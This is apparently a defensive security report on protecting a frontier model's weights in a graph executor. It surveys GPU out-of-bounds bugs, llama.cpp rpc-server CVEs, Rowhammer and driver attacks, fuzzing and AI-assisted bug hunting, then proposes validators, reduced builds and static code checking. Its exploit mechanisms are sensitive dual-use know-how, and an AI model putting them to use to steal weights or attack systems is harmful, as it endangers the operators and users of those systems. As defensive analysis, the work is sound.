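A frontier model's executor runs most of its arithmetic on accelerators, whose memory holds the weights. Out-of-bounds accesses in that memory are less likely to cause a crash. CUDA omits bounds checks for speed, according to *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026). *CuFuzz* (2026) reports that these errors often go undetected because GPUs lack robust hardware error reporting.

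Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, measured how often such errors take effect. They wrote 149 small CUDA programs, each with one deliberate error. A typical program put a known value next to a buffer, overran the buffer, and checked whether the value had changed. The error had a measurable effect in 134 of the programs. The results were identical on a workstation GPU and two data-centre models.

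An overflow on a GPU can run from one live tensor into the next without touching unassigned memory, so nothing stops the program. Memory allocated in the ordinary way also stays readable after the program frees it. Memcheck, Nvidia's tool for detecting memory errors, caught only 18 of the 144 errors it was supposed to cover. It generally missed overflows that landed in a neighbouring live buffer, which is where an attacker would want them.

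Some of these bugs appear only with unusual inputs. Ghosh and colleagues describe a fluid simulation that always starts 256 threads (parallel copies of the same code), each of which reads one entry of a table. The size of the table depends on the user's settings:

```
threads:                                  256
entries in the table, smallest settings:   24
threads that read past the end:           232
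```

With normal settings the table is large enough, so ordinary tests pass. In 20 programs, Ghosh and colleagues found 45 memory bugs that Nvidia's checker had missed. Some occurred inside a single block of memory that the program had divided among several data structures. XLA also packs many tensors into one block, so even a checker that tracked the exact limits of every block would not detect an access that ran past the end of Z into S.

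The GPU gives each process its own page tables, which translate the process's addresses into physical memory. This separation protects the weights from other programs on the same GPU, but not from the executor's own kernels.

A stray write can also let an attacker control what the GPU runs. *WarpGuard* (2026), a proposed defence for GPU programs, cites earlier attacks that used CUDA memory bugs to inject code or redirect a kernel to code already on the GPU. GPUs also don't separate writable memory from executable memory, as *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) notes, so a stray write can alter a kernel's instructions. Such a change might outlast the attacker's graph and affect the next researcher's run.

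An attacker who controls only the GPU still has to get the weights out of the machine. If code on the CPU counts the bytes in each result, the output limit still applies. However, recent work has found two ways to get from the GPU to the CPU, which weakens any defense a company builds on the separation between them.

The first uses a feature called heterogeneous memory management, which gives the CPU and GPU a common address space. Roh, Choi and colleagues showed in *GHost in the Shell* that a memory error in a GPU kernel can then reach the memory of the host process. They defeated ASLR and took control of PyTorch and of Chrome's GPU process, where Chromium also runs its WebNN service. Recent Nvidia drivers turn the feature on by default, even for programs not designed to use it. An executor can copy its data explicitly instead, so a company should make sure the feature is off. Roh and colleagues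 also built a defence that gives the GPU access only to the host memory it needs, with negligible slowdown.

The second way begins with a hardware fault. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Lin and colleagues used this to change the GPU's page tables, which gave an ordinary GPU program access to all of the GPU's memory and let them leak the weights of a language model that another process was running. They then gained full control of the host computer by exploiting the Nvidia driver, which used values from the GPU without checking them. They read the driver's code and found dozens of places where it did this.

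Several conditions make the attack less relevant to an executor. Lin and colleagues ran their own CUDA code, which a graph's author cannot normally do. It is unclear whether permitted tensor operations could access memory in the required pattern. They attacked a workstation GPU, the RTX A6000, with error correction switched off, and the published attack does not work with it on. They also knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on server-class GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, which the RTX A6000 does not use.

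The driver flaws are a more lasting concern because they don't depend on Rowhammer. Any attacker who gains enough control of the GPU to write to the driver's shared buffers could try to exploit them. Lin and colleagues confirmed their exploit on driver versions from 545 to 580.

### llama.cpp's remote backend

llama.cpp, the small language-model program in the earlier line counts, includes a service that closely resembles a graph executor. It is called `rpc-server`, and it lets one computer use the GPUs of another. The first computer sends tensors and a computation graph over the network, and the server runs the graph and returns results. According to llama.cpp's guide to the server, the program by default spreads a model's weights across all available devices, including remote ones. The server therefore holds some of the weights and accepts only a few kinds of command.

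Three of its flaws became public on 12 August 2024. The message describing a tensor included the memory address of the tensor's data, and the server used whatever address the sender supplied without checking it. An attacker could therefore read from any address (OSV's *CVE-2024-42478* (2024)) and write to any address (INCIBE's *CVE-2024-42479* (2024), severity 9.8 out of 10). The server also did not check the number identifying the tensor's data type, so it could read past the end of an internal table and possibly leak memory (OSV's *CVE-2024-42477* (2024)). Build b3561 fixed all three flaws.

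The problem returned in April 2026. The server had bounds checks by then, but skipped them all if a message set the tensor's buffer to 0. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026), an entry in the US national vulnerability database, an attacker could again use a crafted graph message to read and write arbitrary memory in the process. Two other commands leaked memory addresses, so ASLR gave no protection. Together, the flaw and the leaks let anyone who could connect to the server run code on it without logging in.

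Build b8492 fixed that flaw, and build b8585 fixed another that was almost as severe, rated 9.2. The server can store a graph and run it again on request, which saves sending it twice. NVD's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026) describes how an attacker could free the memory a stored graph referred to, fill it with other data, and have the server run the graph on that data. This use-after-free error also led to arbitrary memory access and code execution. The entry appeared on 21 August, but the fix probably dates from the spring, since it came only 93 builds after the earlier fix.

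Two days later, NVD's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) reported that the tensor-unpacking function still did not validate the operation's type or settings. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity and describes its consequences vaguely. It also notes that the original GitHub report was closed automatically because nobody had responded.

The server has a lot to check even though its interface has few commands, which is usually good for security. Each graph message contains many tensors, and each tensor has a type, a shape, a buffer, an address, an operation and settings for that operation. The server has to check all of these fields and the relations between them. In the use-after-free, every field was valid and each command was acceptable by itself, but the order of the commands made them dangerous.

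The worst design decision was to use memory addresses as identifiers. A server that gave each buffer a serial number and looked up the address itself would have avoided the arbitrary reads and writes of 2024, and probably the April 2026 flaw as well. It would also have had no reason to reveal addresses. The service is small enough for this redesign to be practical, but nobody could do the same for all of TensorFlow.

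Graphs for the four candidates normally can't specify raw memory addresses. They refer to tensors by name or number, and the program assigns the memory. XLA and ONNX Runtime are therefore less likely to have flaws as easy to exploit as those in `rpc-server`. An attacker there would more often have to start from a short overflow or a wrong size.

The service is also experimental. llama.cpp's guide calls it a "fragile and insecure" proof of concept and tells users never to run it on an open network or in a sensitive environment. The project's security policy repeats the advice about untrusted networks and says that volunteers maintain the project on a "reasonable-effort basis". It would be unfair to judge Google's or Microsoft's software by this record. But the case shows that an attacker can use a malformed graph to take control of the process holding the weights, and that fixing the reported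 flaws one at a time left others in the same small component.

### What governments are known to use

Google's threat intelligence group tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, 2026). About 35 percent of the 2025 flaws were memory-safety errors. Google attributed at least ten of the 90 to espionage groups linked to China, twice as many as the year before.

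Governments also buy exploits. According to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*, Google looked at who first used each of 42 zero-days. States were first in 12 cases and commercial spyware companies in 15. This was the first year Google attributed more zero-days to spyware companies than to state espionage groups.

These numbers seem small next to RAND's attacker with 50 zero-days, or the 400 that $1 billion could buy, and no country appears to have used close to 50 in a year. But Google can count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and a top-priority operation has the most reason to save its zero-days for a few targets. A group that wanted only one model's weights might need just two or three zero-days, and might never use them anywhere else.

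Two of the 2025 cases resemble the executor's problem. In the first, attackers used a series of graphics commands to trigger a use-after-free in Qualcomm's GPU library for Android phones, which let them run code in Chrome's GPU process. They combined it with one flaw in Chrome's renderer and another in the GPU's driver. In the second, attackers used graphics calls that the browser had not properly validated to trigger an out-of-bounds write in the library for Arm's Mali GPUs. A tensor graph also reaches a hardware maker's library as a series of permitted commands, so attackers with this experience would not have to learn a new kind of exploit.

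Chinese operators may also be stealing source code that would help them find more flaws. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign against technology companies that targeted intellectual property, potentially including source code. A company that writes its own executor should therefore assume that a state can obtain the code and search it for flaws for months, as it can with the open-source candidates.

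None of these known attacks involved a machine-learning runtime. Just over half of the zero-days attributed to state espionage groups affected network and security equipment, which usually gives an intruder a way into the whole network. There is no sign that attackers have used the llama.cpp flaws either. In an assessment attached to MITRE's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026), the US agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the use-after-free as of 24 August 2026, although it rated the technical impact as "total". OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) shows that the April flaw was not on the list of known exploited flaws.

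This is weak evidence that runtimes are safe from state-level attackers. Few companies, if any, offer outsiders a graph executor with valuable weights behind it, so attackers have had little reason to try. A theft could also be very hard to notice. If an attacker exploited a silent error on a GPU and received the data in ordinary output tensors, there would be no crash to investigate and no unusual network connection.

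## Finding and removing the bugs

A company that wants to use one of the four candidates can search it for flaws before an attacker does. Researchers have searched TensorFlow and PyTorch in at least three quite different ways, and with each they found flaws that earlier searches had missed.

### Odd tensors for every kernel

A simple fuzzer changes bytes at random. That works badly on operator kernels, because most random bytes don't form a tensor of the right type and the framework rejects them before the kernel runs. In 2022, Christou and colleagues solved this problem in IvySyn by reading the types from the C++ source code, which has to declare them. The tool works in four steps:

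1. It finds the kernels in the source code and wraps each one in fuzzing code.
2. It runs the framework's own tests. When a test calls a wrapped kernel, fuzzing starts there, with the rest of the program already set up correctly.
3. It calls the kernel repeatedly with arguments of the right type but strange content, such as tensors with a dimension of zero. Christou and colleagues chose these arguments after studying about 240 TensorFlow CVEs.
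4. If the kernel crashes, it writes a short Python program that causes the same crash.

IvySyn tested 412 of TensorFlow's 669 kernels and 747 of PyTorch's 1,669. It spent no more than 20 minutes on each, so a full pass over these kernels takes at most 386 hours on one processor thread, which costs very little. IvySyn crashed 184 kernels and produced Python programs that reproduce the crash for 135 of them. The frameworks' developers fixed 61 previously unknown flaws and assigned 39 CVE numbers. Tensors with random dimension sizes caused 46 of the 135 crashes, more than any other kind of input.

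Google already had a fuzzer for TensorFlow called Atheris, which favours inputs that reach new branches of the code. On the same 308 TensorFlow kernels, IvySyn crashed 80 in about 9 hours, while Atheris crashed 64 in about 85 hours, even though Christou and colleagues had given it IvySyn's type information. Evidently, anyone could trigger many of the flaws easily by sending absurd values of the right type.

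A kernel may still be unsafe even if IvySyn finds no bug in it. The tool fills each tensor with a single repeated value, skips TensorFlow kernels that share data with other kernels, and does not vary the settings that TensorFlow fixes when it builds a graph, all of which a hostile researcher can change. It looks for crashes, so it could overlook a short stray read like the one in ONNX Runtime's `ArrayFeatureExtractor`.

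### Extreme settings that pass every check

Some GPU errors appear only with unusual settings that the framework accepts as valid. To find them, *GPU-Fuzz* describes each operation as a set of equations and uses a solver to pick the numbers. For a convolution, which slides a small window over an image, the main equation relates the input height H_in to the output height H_out:

```
H_out = (H_in + 2P - D(K - 1) - 1) / S + 1

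P = padding, K = window size, D = spacing inside the window, S = step

H_in = 128, P = 1, D = 1, K = 5, S = 1:
H_out = (128 + 2 - 4 - 1) / 1 + 1 = 126
```

After each solution, the fuzzer excludes one of the values it has just used, so the solver must choose new settings. The fuzzer then runs the operation in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle under Nvidia's memory checker.

This method found 13 new bugs, seven of them memory errors. Five of the seven were silent, meaning the program kept running as if nothing had happened. In PyTorch's transposed convolution, for example, the code stored a 64-bit element count in 32 bits, started the wrong number of GPU threads, and wrote outside the output. In the same paper's four-hour runs on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz reported an average of 26 memory errors per run, while NNSmith, a fuzzer that generates whole networks, found none. Those 26 probably include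 the same bug several times, since the whole project found only 13 bugs.

All 13 bugs were in convolution, pooling, padding or sparse matrix multiplication. The tests also covered ordinary matrix multiplication and element-by-element arithmetic but found no new bugs in them. An allowlist for language models would therefore have excluded most or all of the 13. This is consistent with the record of TensorFlow's most popular kernels.

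However, the coverage is narrow and slow to extend. Two experts needed about a month to write 45 rules for 13 operators. At that pace, the roughly 200 operators in the ONNX standard would take 15 months, although a language model could probably draft the rules faster. Nvidia's checker also generally misses overflows from one live tensor into the next, so a clean result is little evidence that there are none.

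### A language model that reads the source

In *Rise From The Ashes*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) searched PyTorch for bugs without running it. Their tool, PHOENIX, starts from 56 descriptions of what can go wrong, 40 drawn from past PyTorch fixes and 16 from general types of security weakness. For each description, a language model (GPT-5.4) names a function that might contain a similar mistake, and a search tool fetches the function's code. The model then writes a structured summary of how a tensor's shape, type and memory pass between Python, C++ and GPU code, and looks for an assumption that one layer relies on but no other layer has checked. PHOENIX does this ten times per description, so a full search produces up to 560 summaries.

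PHOENIX raised 36 alarms, of which 31 were real bugs, a false-alarm rate of 14 percent. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 of the bugs and merged 20 patches. Two conventional analysers together raised 390 alarms and found one real bug. When Yang and colleagues removed the step that fetches real code, PHOENIX's false-alarm rate rose to 60 percent because the model hallucinated code.

One of the bugs was a missing pair of parentheses in code that coordinates several GPUs. The code divides a block of memory into channels and rejects any channel number that is too high. With invented sizes of 1,024 bytes, 4 bytes per entry and 8 processes, the mistake looks like this:

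```
intended:   1,024 / (4 × 8) = 32 channels
written:    1,024 / 4 × 8   = 2,048 channels
```

The check therefore accepts channels far beyond the end of the block. PHOENIX found this bug by reading the line, whereas a fuzzer would need the right multi-GPU set-up to trigger it. The 31 bugs PHOENIX found also include slow algorithms and misleading diagnostics, so fewer than 31 could expose weights.

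### Estimating what remains

If a new method finds bugs that older methods missed, there were still bugs left to find. The overlap between the bugs found in two searches gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Here is an example with invented numbers. One tool finds 40 bugs and another finds 30, of which 12 are the same:

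```
share of the first tool's bugs that the second also found:   12 / 40 = 30%
if the second tool finds 30% of all bugs:                    30 / 0.30 = 100 in total
different bugs found so far:                                 40 + 30 - 12 = 58
still hidden:                                                100 - 58 = 42
```

The calculation assumes that both tools searched the same version of the same code, that testers can tell when two reports describe the same bug, and that one tool finding a bug does not change the chance that the other finds it. It also assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find, which is not true of real bugs. The estimate is too low if both tools find the easy bugs, because the overlap is then too large, and too high if the tools look for different kinds of bug, because the overlap is then too small.

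Two of the studies give enough numbers to do this. Christou and colleagues compared IvySyn with DocTer, a fuzzer that relies on expert-checked rules, on 125 TensorFlow and 105 PyTorch kernels. Yang and colleagues compared PHOENIX with TitanFuzz and WhiteFox, two fuzzers that use language models.

| Searches compared | First | Second | Both | Found so far | Estimated total | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
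| IvySyn and DocTer, TensorFlow | 19 | 16 | 9 | 26 | 34 | 8 |
| IvySyn and DocTer, PyTorch | 14 | 9 | 5 | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| TitanFuzz and WhiteFox, PyTorch | 12 | 15 | 7 | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| PHOENIX and both of those fuzzers, PyTorch | 31 | 20 | 1 | 50 | 620 | 570 |

The estimates in the last two rows are for the same framework but differ by a factor of about 100. Judging by the two fuzzers alone, PyTorch had about six bugs left, but PHOENIX then found 30 that neither had found. The estimate of 570 is not reliable either, because it rests on a single shared bug and PHOENIX looks for problems that a fuzzer can't detect. Still, comparing similar tools clearly makes the search look more complete than it is. A company should compare searches that work differently, and count only memory errors in the code its executor can reach.

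Some newly discovered bugs come from recently added code rather than from the existing stock of bugs. A company that freezes its version can tell the two apart by repeating the same searches on that version and checking whether they find fewer new bugs over time.

### AI-driven discovery in 2026

AI has made searching for bugs much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on the CyberGym benchmark rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. CyberGym gives the model a description of a known flaw, and the model has to write an input that triggers it. Anthropic describes this as a test of finding vulnerabilities, but it is closer to what an attacker does after reading an advisory.

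The distinction matters in judging Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. On benchmarks that mostly test exploit development, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations published serious vulnerabilities at a rate 262 percent above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage, so the organisations may simply have searched more.

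VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 CVEs published across all software in 2026 by 9 November, and credits Anthropic with finding 442 of them, about 0.5 percent. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442.

Repairs have not kept pace with reports. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software:

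| Up to 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. VulnCheck counts fewer, 217, because it includes only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Both figures leave out some repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also use Mythos on their own products and fix what they find without listing it in the ledger. Those products could include ONNX Runtime, though no public evidence shows that they do.

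The 94 percent confirmation rate may also make the results look better than they are. It includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, they decided that 19 of 34 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. The other nine were still pending.

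Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as bugs that match another of Anthropic's own findings, so they can't be used to estimate how often outsiders find the same flaw. VulnCheck seems to misread them as a sign that other people found the bugs first.

### AI-found flaws in the four candidates

None of the CVEs that Anthropic's dashboard listed on 2 November concerns TensorFlow, XLA, PyTorch or ONNX Runtime. This is only weak evidence that Claude has found nothing in them, because Anthropic withholds a project's name until its disclosure period ends.

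Academic researchers have named the frameworks more openly. *Rise From The Ashes* describes 31 bugs in PyTorch. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes FUEL, a fuzzer in which a language model writes test programs and learns from the results. FUEL found 98 bugs in PyTorch and six in TensorFlow. Developers confirmed 87 of the PyTorch bugs and had fixed 53 of those. They confirmed all six TensorFlow bugs but had fixed none. One of the TensorFlow bugs, CVE-2025-55559, lets an attacker crash a program through a particular padding setting in a convolution.

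The clearest public sign of AI-assisted bug-finding in ONNX Runtime is the Copilot analysis in the `ArrayFeatureExtractor` report. There seem to be no published reports of AI finding memory errors in XLA's own optimiser or code generator. But XLA has had little outside scrutiny, so a company should expect a thorough AI search to find some.

### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

The optimistic case is that software contains a finite number of flaws and defenders can look for them before attackers do. After curl's developers had used several other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. A frontier AI company is also unusually well placed to search. It has its own strongest models before outsiders do, it can test the version it runs, and it can repair its private copy without waiting for Google, Meta or Microsoft. It can also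 afford to pay people to check the results, unlike the volunteers who maintain many open-source projects.

However, attackers can search the same open-source code, and they need only one or two usable flaws. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have warned about AI's effect on cyberattacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep such AI capabilities away from malicious users. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) refers in its full title to small models that find memory-safety flaws at scale on ordinary GPUs. A state can run such models in private, where no AI company can notice the search.

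Attackers also have less validation to do. Anthropic said in October that a shortage of people to validate findings was holding it back. An attacker can instead have a model build an exploit and test whether it works, and Mythos Preview improved most at building exploits. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both found that the model could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack. In an executor, those bugs might be an address leak and a short overflow.

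Waiting for official fixes is also becoming more dangerous. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different people and models increasingly find the same bug. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore normally give maintainers 30 days, down from 90, to fix a serious flaw before disclosing it, whereas Nvidia had more than four months for the TensorRT flaw.

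Repairing bugs protects an executor more when the attacker tends to find the same bugs as the company. Suppose an executor has 20 exploitable flaws and the company finds and repairs 18. If an attacker has an independent 50 percent chance of finding each of the other two, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 percent. If the attacker's tools closely resemble the company's, they will mostly rediscover the 18 repaired flaws, and the chance will be much lower. The small overlap between the bugs found by PHOENIX and by the fuzzers is worrying because it suggests that a new method can find bugs that existing ones miss, and a state with 1,000 specialists can develop a method that nobody else has.

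Using AI to search for bugs probably helps an executor's owner more than it helps most defenders, and the owner should use it. But the estimates are too uncertain to show that no exploitable flaws remain, and a state may have found some years before the owner started looking.

### Repairs that remove a whole class of error

A more reliable approach is to make a type of mistake harmless wherever it occurs. Developers can do this with checked libraries, compiler-inserted checks, or a language that doesn't allow the mistake.

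The C++ standard library has a hardened mode that stops the program when code uses an index past the end of a list. Google reported in 2024 that similar checks slowed its services by an average of about 0.3 percent. A company could easily switch this mode on for an executor, but its checks don't cover raw memory addresses or the Eigen mathematics library, and many kernels use one or the other.

Kernels would need a checked way to read tensors, but the checks don't have to be slow. In the small graph, multiplying X by W takes 24 multiplications and 48 reads. The kernel can confirm once, before the loop, that X has three columns and W has three rows, instead of checking every read. This makes all 48 reads safe if the loop is correct. Operations that look up entries by position need a check for each position, but a language model fetches thousands of numbers per position, so the check adds little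 time. XLA already builds such checks into its operations by clamping indices.

Compiler-inserted checks need no changes to the kernels. AddressSanitizer, the tool that Christou and colleagues used to classify crashes, surrounds each object with forbidden memory and tests every access. It typically slows a program by a factor of two, according to its documentation. That may be acceptable on the CPU side of an executor, since most of the computation runs on the GPU. If CPU code takes 5 percent of a run, doubling that time makes the run 5 percent longer.

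AddressSanitizer's developers built it for testing and warn against using it in production because its support code is not hardened. An attacker who chooses the offset of a memory access can also jump over the forbidden area around one object and land in another live object. AddressSanitizer also doesn't cover GPU kernels, so Christou and colleagues could not classify four of their PyTorch crashes.

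Compilers can also add checks that stop a program when signed arithmetic overflows. These would have caught the bug with the 346-frame video, whose size didn't fit in 32 bits. They would not catch the transposed convolution bug in *GPU-Fuzz*, where the code explicitly converts a 64-bit number to 32 bits, because the compiler treats explicit conversions as intentional. Developers would have to find such conversions and replace them with a function that fails if the number doesn't fit.

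Rust goes further, because its compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory and adds bounds checks where it can't verify an access in advance. The graph parser, the allowlist check and the shape rules are the sensible places to start, because they read the attacker's bytes. They are small compared with the kernels and do little heavy arithmetic, so extra checks would hardly affect speed.

Rust still allows "unsafe" blocks that skip the usual rules, and programs need them to control hardware or call C libraries. Anthropic's dashboard lists an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, Amazon's Rust program for running virtual machines, and a use-after-free error in a Rust file of Suricata, a network monitor. A Rust executor would need unsafe code to call Nvidia's libraries, so reviewers should concentrate on those calls.

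WebAssembly, a format that browsers use to run compiled programs, offers a weaker kind of safety. A company could compile existing C++ code to WebAssembly, which would restrict the code to one fixed block of memory. *Walma* (2026) explains that a stray write inside that block does not stop the program, which continues with corrupted data. A faulty kernel can also still read the weights if they are in the same block.

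### Code that these repairs don't reach

Recompiling the executor does not protect the code that XLA and TorchInductor generate later. The C++ compiler could add the same checks to TorchInductor's CPU code, making that code somewhat slower, but not to its GPU code. One of the PyTorch bugs in *GPU-Fuzz* was an integer overflow in `torch.compile` that produced an impossible number of GPU threads, so the code generator's arithmetic also needs checking.

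Nvidia ships its libraries as machine code, so a company using them can't recompile them with extra checks. *GPU-Fuzz* traces one silent out-of-bounds write in PyTorch to address arithmetic in cuSPARSE, Nvidia's library for matrices that are mostly zeros. A Rust program that called the same function with the same matrix would presumably corrupt the same memory. The company can check the inputs before each call, but it has to guess which ones Nvidia's code mishandles.

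The GPU driver is even harder to secure, because much of it runs with operating-system kernel privileges. Changing XLA, PyTorch or ONNX Runtime can't remove the flaws that Lin and colleagues found in Nvidia's driver, so the company must either wait for Nvidia to fix them or limit what an attacker gains by exploiting one.

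## Shrinking and confining the executor

Searching for bugs leaves an unknown number behind, and a company can't repair Nvidia's software itself. But it can reduce how much software a hostile graph reaches and how much an attacker gains by breaking it. Four measures shrink the trusted code base:

| Measure | What leaves the trusted code base | What stays | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
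| Smaller graph language | Most kernels, custom calls, complex file formats | Permitted kernels, the compiler or runtime, Nvidia's software | Unusual operations, variable shapes |
| Smaller build | Unused kernels, sometimes the optimiser | The loader, the remaining kernels, Nvidia's software | New operations until the next build |
| Compiling outside | The optimiser and code generator, if something checks their output | The checker, Nvidia's libraries and driver | Fast turnaround |
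| A sandbox for each graph | The parser, shape inference and optimiser, if they have their own sandbox | Kernels, the driver, the sandbox | Speed |

None of these measures stops a graph from returning weights as an ordinary output, so the company also needs a limit on outgoing data that still works after an attacker takes over the executor.

### A small language and its validator

A validator is a program that reads a graph before the executor does and rejects it if it breaks any of a fixed set of rules. Here the rules would allow only a few dozen types of operation, require every dimension to be a fixed number, and forbid custom calls, external files and loops. The validator needs the shapes of the weights but not their values, so it can run on a machine that never holds the weights.

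For the small graph, a researcher would submit something like this:

```
X: 2×3, 4 bytes per number
Z = MatMul(X, W)
S = Add(Z, b)
P = Softmax(S)
return P
```

The validator would then make these checks:

| Check | Small graph | Example of a rejected graph |
|---|---|---|
| Number of operations | 3 | One with a billion operations |
| Operations on the list, with the right number of inputs | MatMul 2, Add 2, Softmax 1 | One that calls `read_file` |
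| One definition for each name, before its first use | Z, S and P | One with duplicate names or a loop |
| Matching shapes | X has 3 columns and W has 3 rows; Z has 4 columns and b has 4 numbers | One with an X of shape 2×5 |
| Memory | 24 bytes for X and 32 each for Z, S and P, so 120 in total | One whose dimensions overflow when multiplied |
| Outputs | P, 32 bytes, counted against the output limit | One that returns W by name |

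If the graph passes, the validator writes a new one from its own records and deletes the original, as Chromium's service does with graphs from web pages.

The memory check can make many kernel bugs unreachable. For example, if the validator rejects every tensor with more than 2³¹ − 1 entries, a kernel that stores the number of entries in a signed 32-bit integer can't overflow. The limit would rarely affect researchers, since a weight matrix of 16,384 × 65,536 has only 2³⁰ entries. But at two bytes per entry, that matrix takes up 2³¹ bytes, one more than a signed 32-bit integer can hold. A kernel that counts bytes would still overflow, so the company would have to set the limit in bytes or check how each kernel counts.

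The validator can't check an index that the graph computes while it runs, but it can insert a clamp before every lookup. The clamp is reliable with prebuilt kernels, but not with a compiler that may optimise it away.

Thirty operations with 50 lines of rules each would take 1,500 lines, and a complete validator might need 3,000 to 5,000. These figures are guesses, but a program of that size is small enough for the manual review that RAND wants at SL4. The code behind the validator is still far too large for manual review.

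Researchers would have to pad their inputs and do without loops, so a graph that generates 500 tokens would need 500 copies of the model's operations. The company could avoid this by offering token generation as a single built-in operation. A researcher who invents a new operation would have to build it from permitted ones or wait for a review.

### Smaller builds

A reduced build leaves the code for unneeded operations out of the program, so that code is absent even if an attacker gets around the allowlist. ONNX Runtime's *Reduced operator config file* describes a script that reads a set of models and lists the operators they use. The company can edit that list by hand, and the build then includes only the kernels for the listed operators. According to ONNX Runtime's guide to custom builds, the company can also leave out support for data types it doesn't need.

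The guide describes an even smaller "minimal build", which can't read ONNX files, only .ort files that other software has to produce in advance. According to ONNX Runtime's *ORT Format Model Runtime Optimization*, minimal builds also leave out some or all of the graph optimiser.

This removes several places where ONNX Runtime had flaws in 2026, but it makes the company depend on the .ort loader, which also had flaws. If researchers could submit .ort files directly, they could attack that loader with any bytes they liked. The company should therefore accept only validated graphs and convert them to .ort itself, on a machine without weights. Even then, an attacker who took over the converter could produce a malicious .ort file.

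Microsoft presents these builds as a way to save space on phones and in web pages, not as a security feature. The guide gives no sizes, so a company would have to build its own version and measure it. A runtime can be as small as TensorFlow Lite's 1.9 megabytes, but TensorFlow Lite has many security advisories, so small size alone does not make a runtime secure.

Developers can also build ExecuTorch, PyTorch's runtime for phones and other small devices, with only the operators and data types that a given model uses. According to PyTorch's documentation, the runtime's kernel table has room for 2,000 entries by default, but in a selective build the exact set of kernels is known in advance. An auditor could then list every kernel that a graph can call, which is difficult with a full framework.

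IREE, an open-source compiler with its own small runtime, compiles a model in advance into a file of bytecode, a compact set of instructions for an interpreter. According to IREE's documentation, the bytecode has no pointers, partly for security, so a program can't simply name a memory address and read it.

IREE also has a verifier that checks whether bytecode is well formed before it runs. Developers can switch it off to save space, but a comment in the settings advises leaving it on wherever untrusted input is possible. Another comment notes that an optional speed-up adds 20 to 30 kilobytes, which suggests how small the interpreter is. IREE's *Refreshing VM performance by separating verification and tweaking buffer access* records the move of most of the interpreter's checks into the verifier, and describes the verifier as "pretty exhaustive" but notes that it might still need additions.

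IREE's bytecode verifier covers only part of what an attacker could submit. The bytecode mostly coordinates the work, while the GPU's tensor arithmetic is in separately compiled kernels that the verifier doesn't check. The runtime can also load native shared libraries, a feature that an executor should leave out.

Some other bytecode offers no protection. In a forum exchange about Wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly, bjorn3 explained that its precompiled Pulley bytecode can read and write any memory on the host, so running it safely requires trusting whoever produced it (Ilya and bjorn3, 2025). A company would have to find out what a verifier proves about any precompiled format before relying on it.

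### Compiling on a machine without weights

XLA needs the shapes of W and b to compile the small graph, but not their values. The company can therefore run XLA or TorchInductor on a separate machine and send only the machine code to the executor. A graph that exploits a flaw in the optimiser then takes over a machine that doesn't hold those values.

However, that machine produces the code that will later run on the weights. An attacker who controls it can replace the compiler's output with any code. The company can erase the machine after every graph so that one researcher's attack can't affect another's code, but the attacker's own graph still compiles to hostile code, and the compromised machine's signature on that code would be valid.

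Comparing the output of two compilers doesn't help much either. Two uncompromised compilers produce different machine code for the same graph, so the company would have to run both versions on fake weights and compare the results. But malicious code can behave normally until it detects real weights.

The company needs to check the machine code itself. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, describe a system that validates GPU code by static analysis, meaning that it examines the code without running it. For each memory access, a checker of this kind has to work out which addresses are possible. Take the earlier example of a table with 12 entries, where an optimiser wrongly removed half of the bounds check:

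```
j = min(max(i, 0), 11)    j is between 0 and 11     accept
j = min(i, 11)            j may be negative         reject
```

The checker rejects the second version whether a bug or an attacker produced it. For memory errors, this would take the optimiser and LLVM out of the trusted code base, because the checker would catch their mistakes. In Honeycomb, the trusted code base was 18 times smaller than in Linux-based systems, and language models ran about 2 percent slower, though the models were BERT and NanoGPT, which are tiny by current standards.

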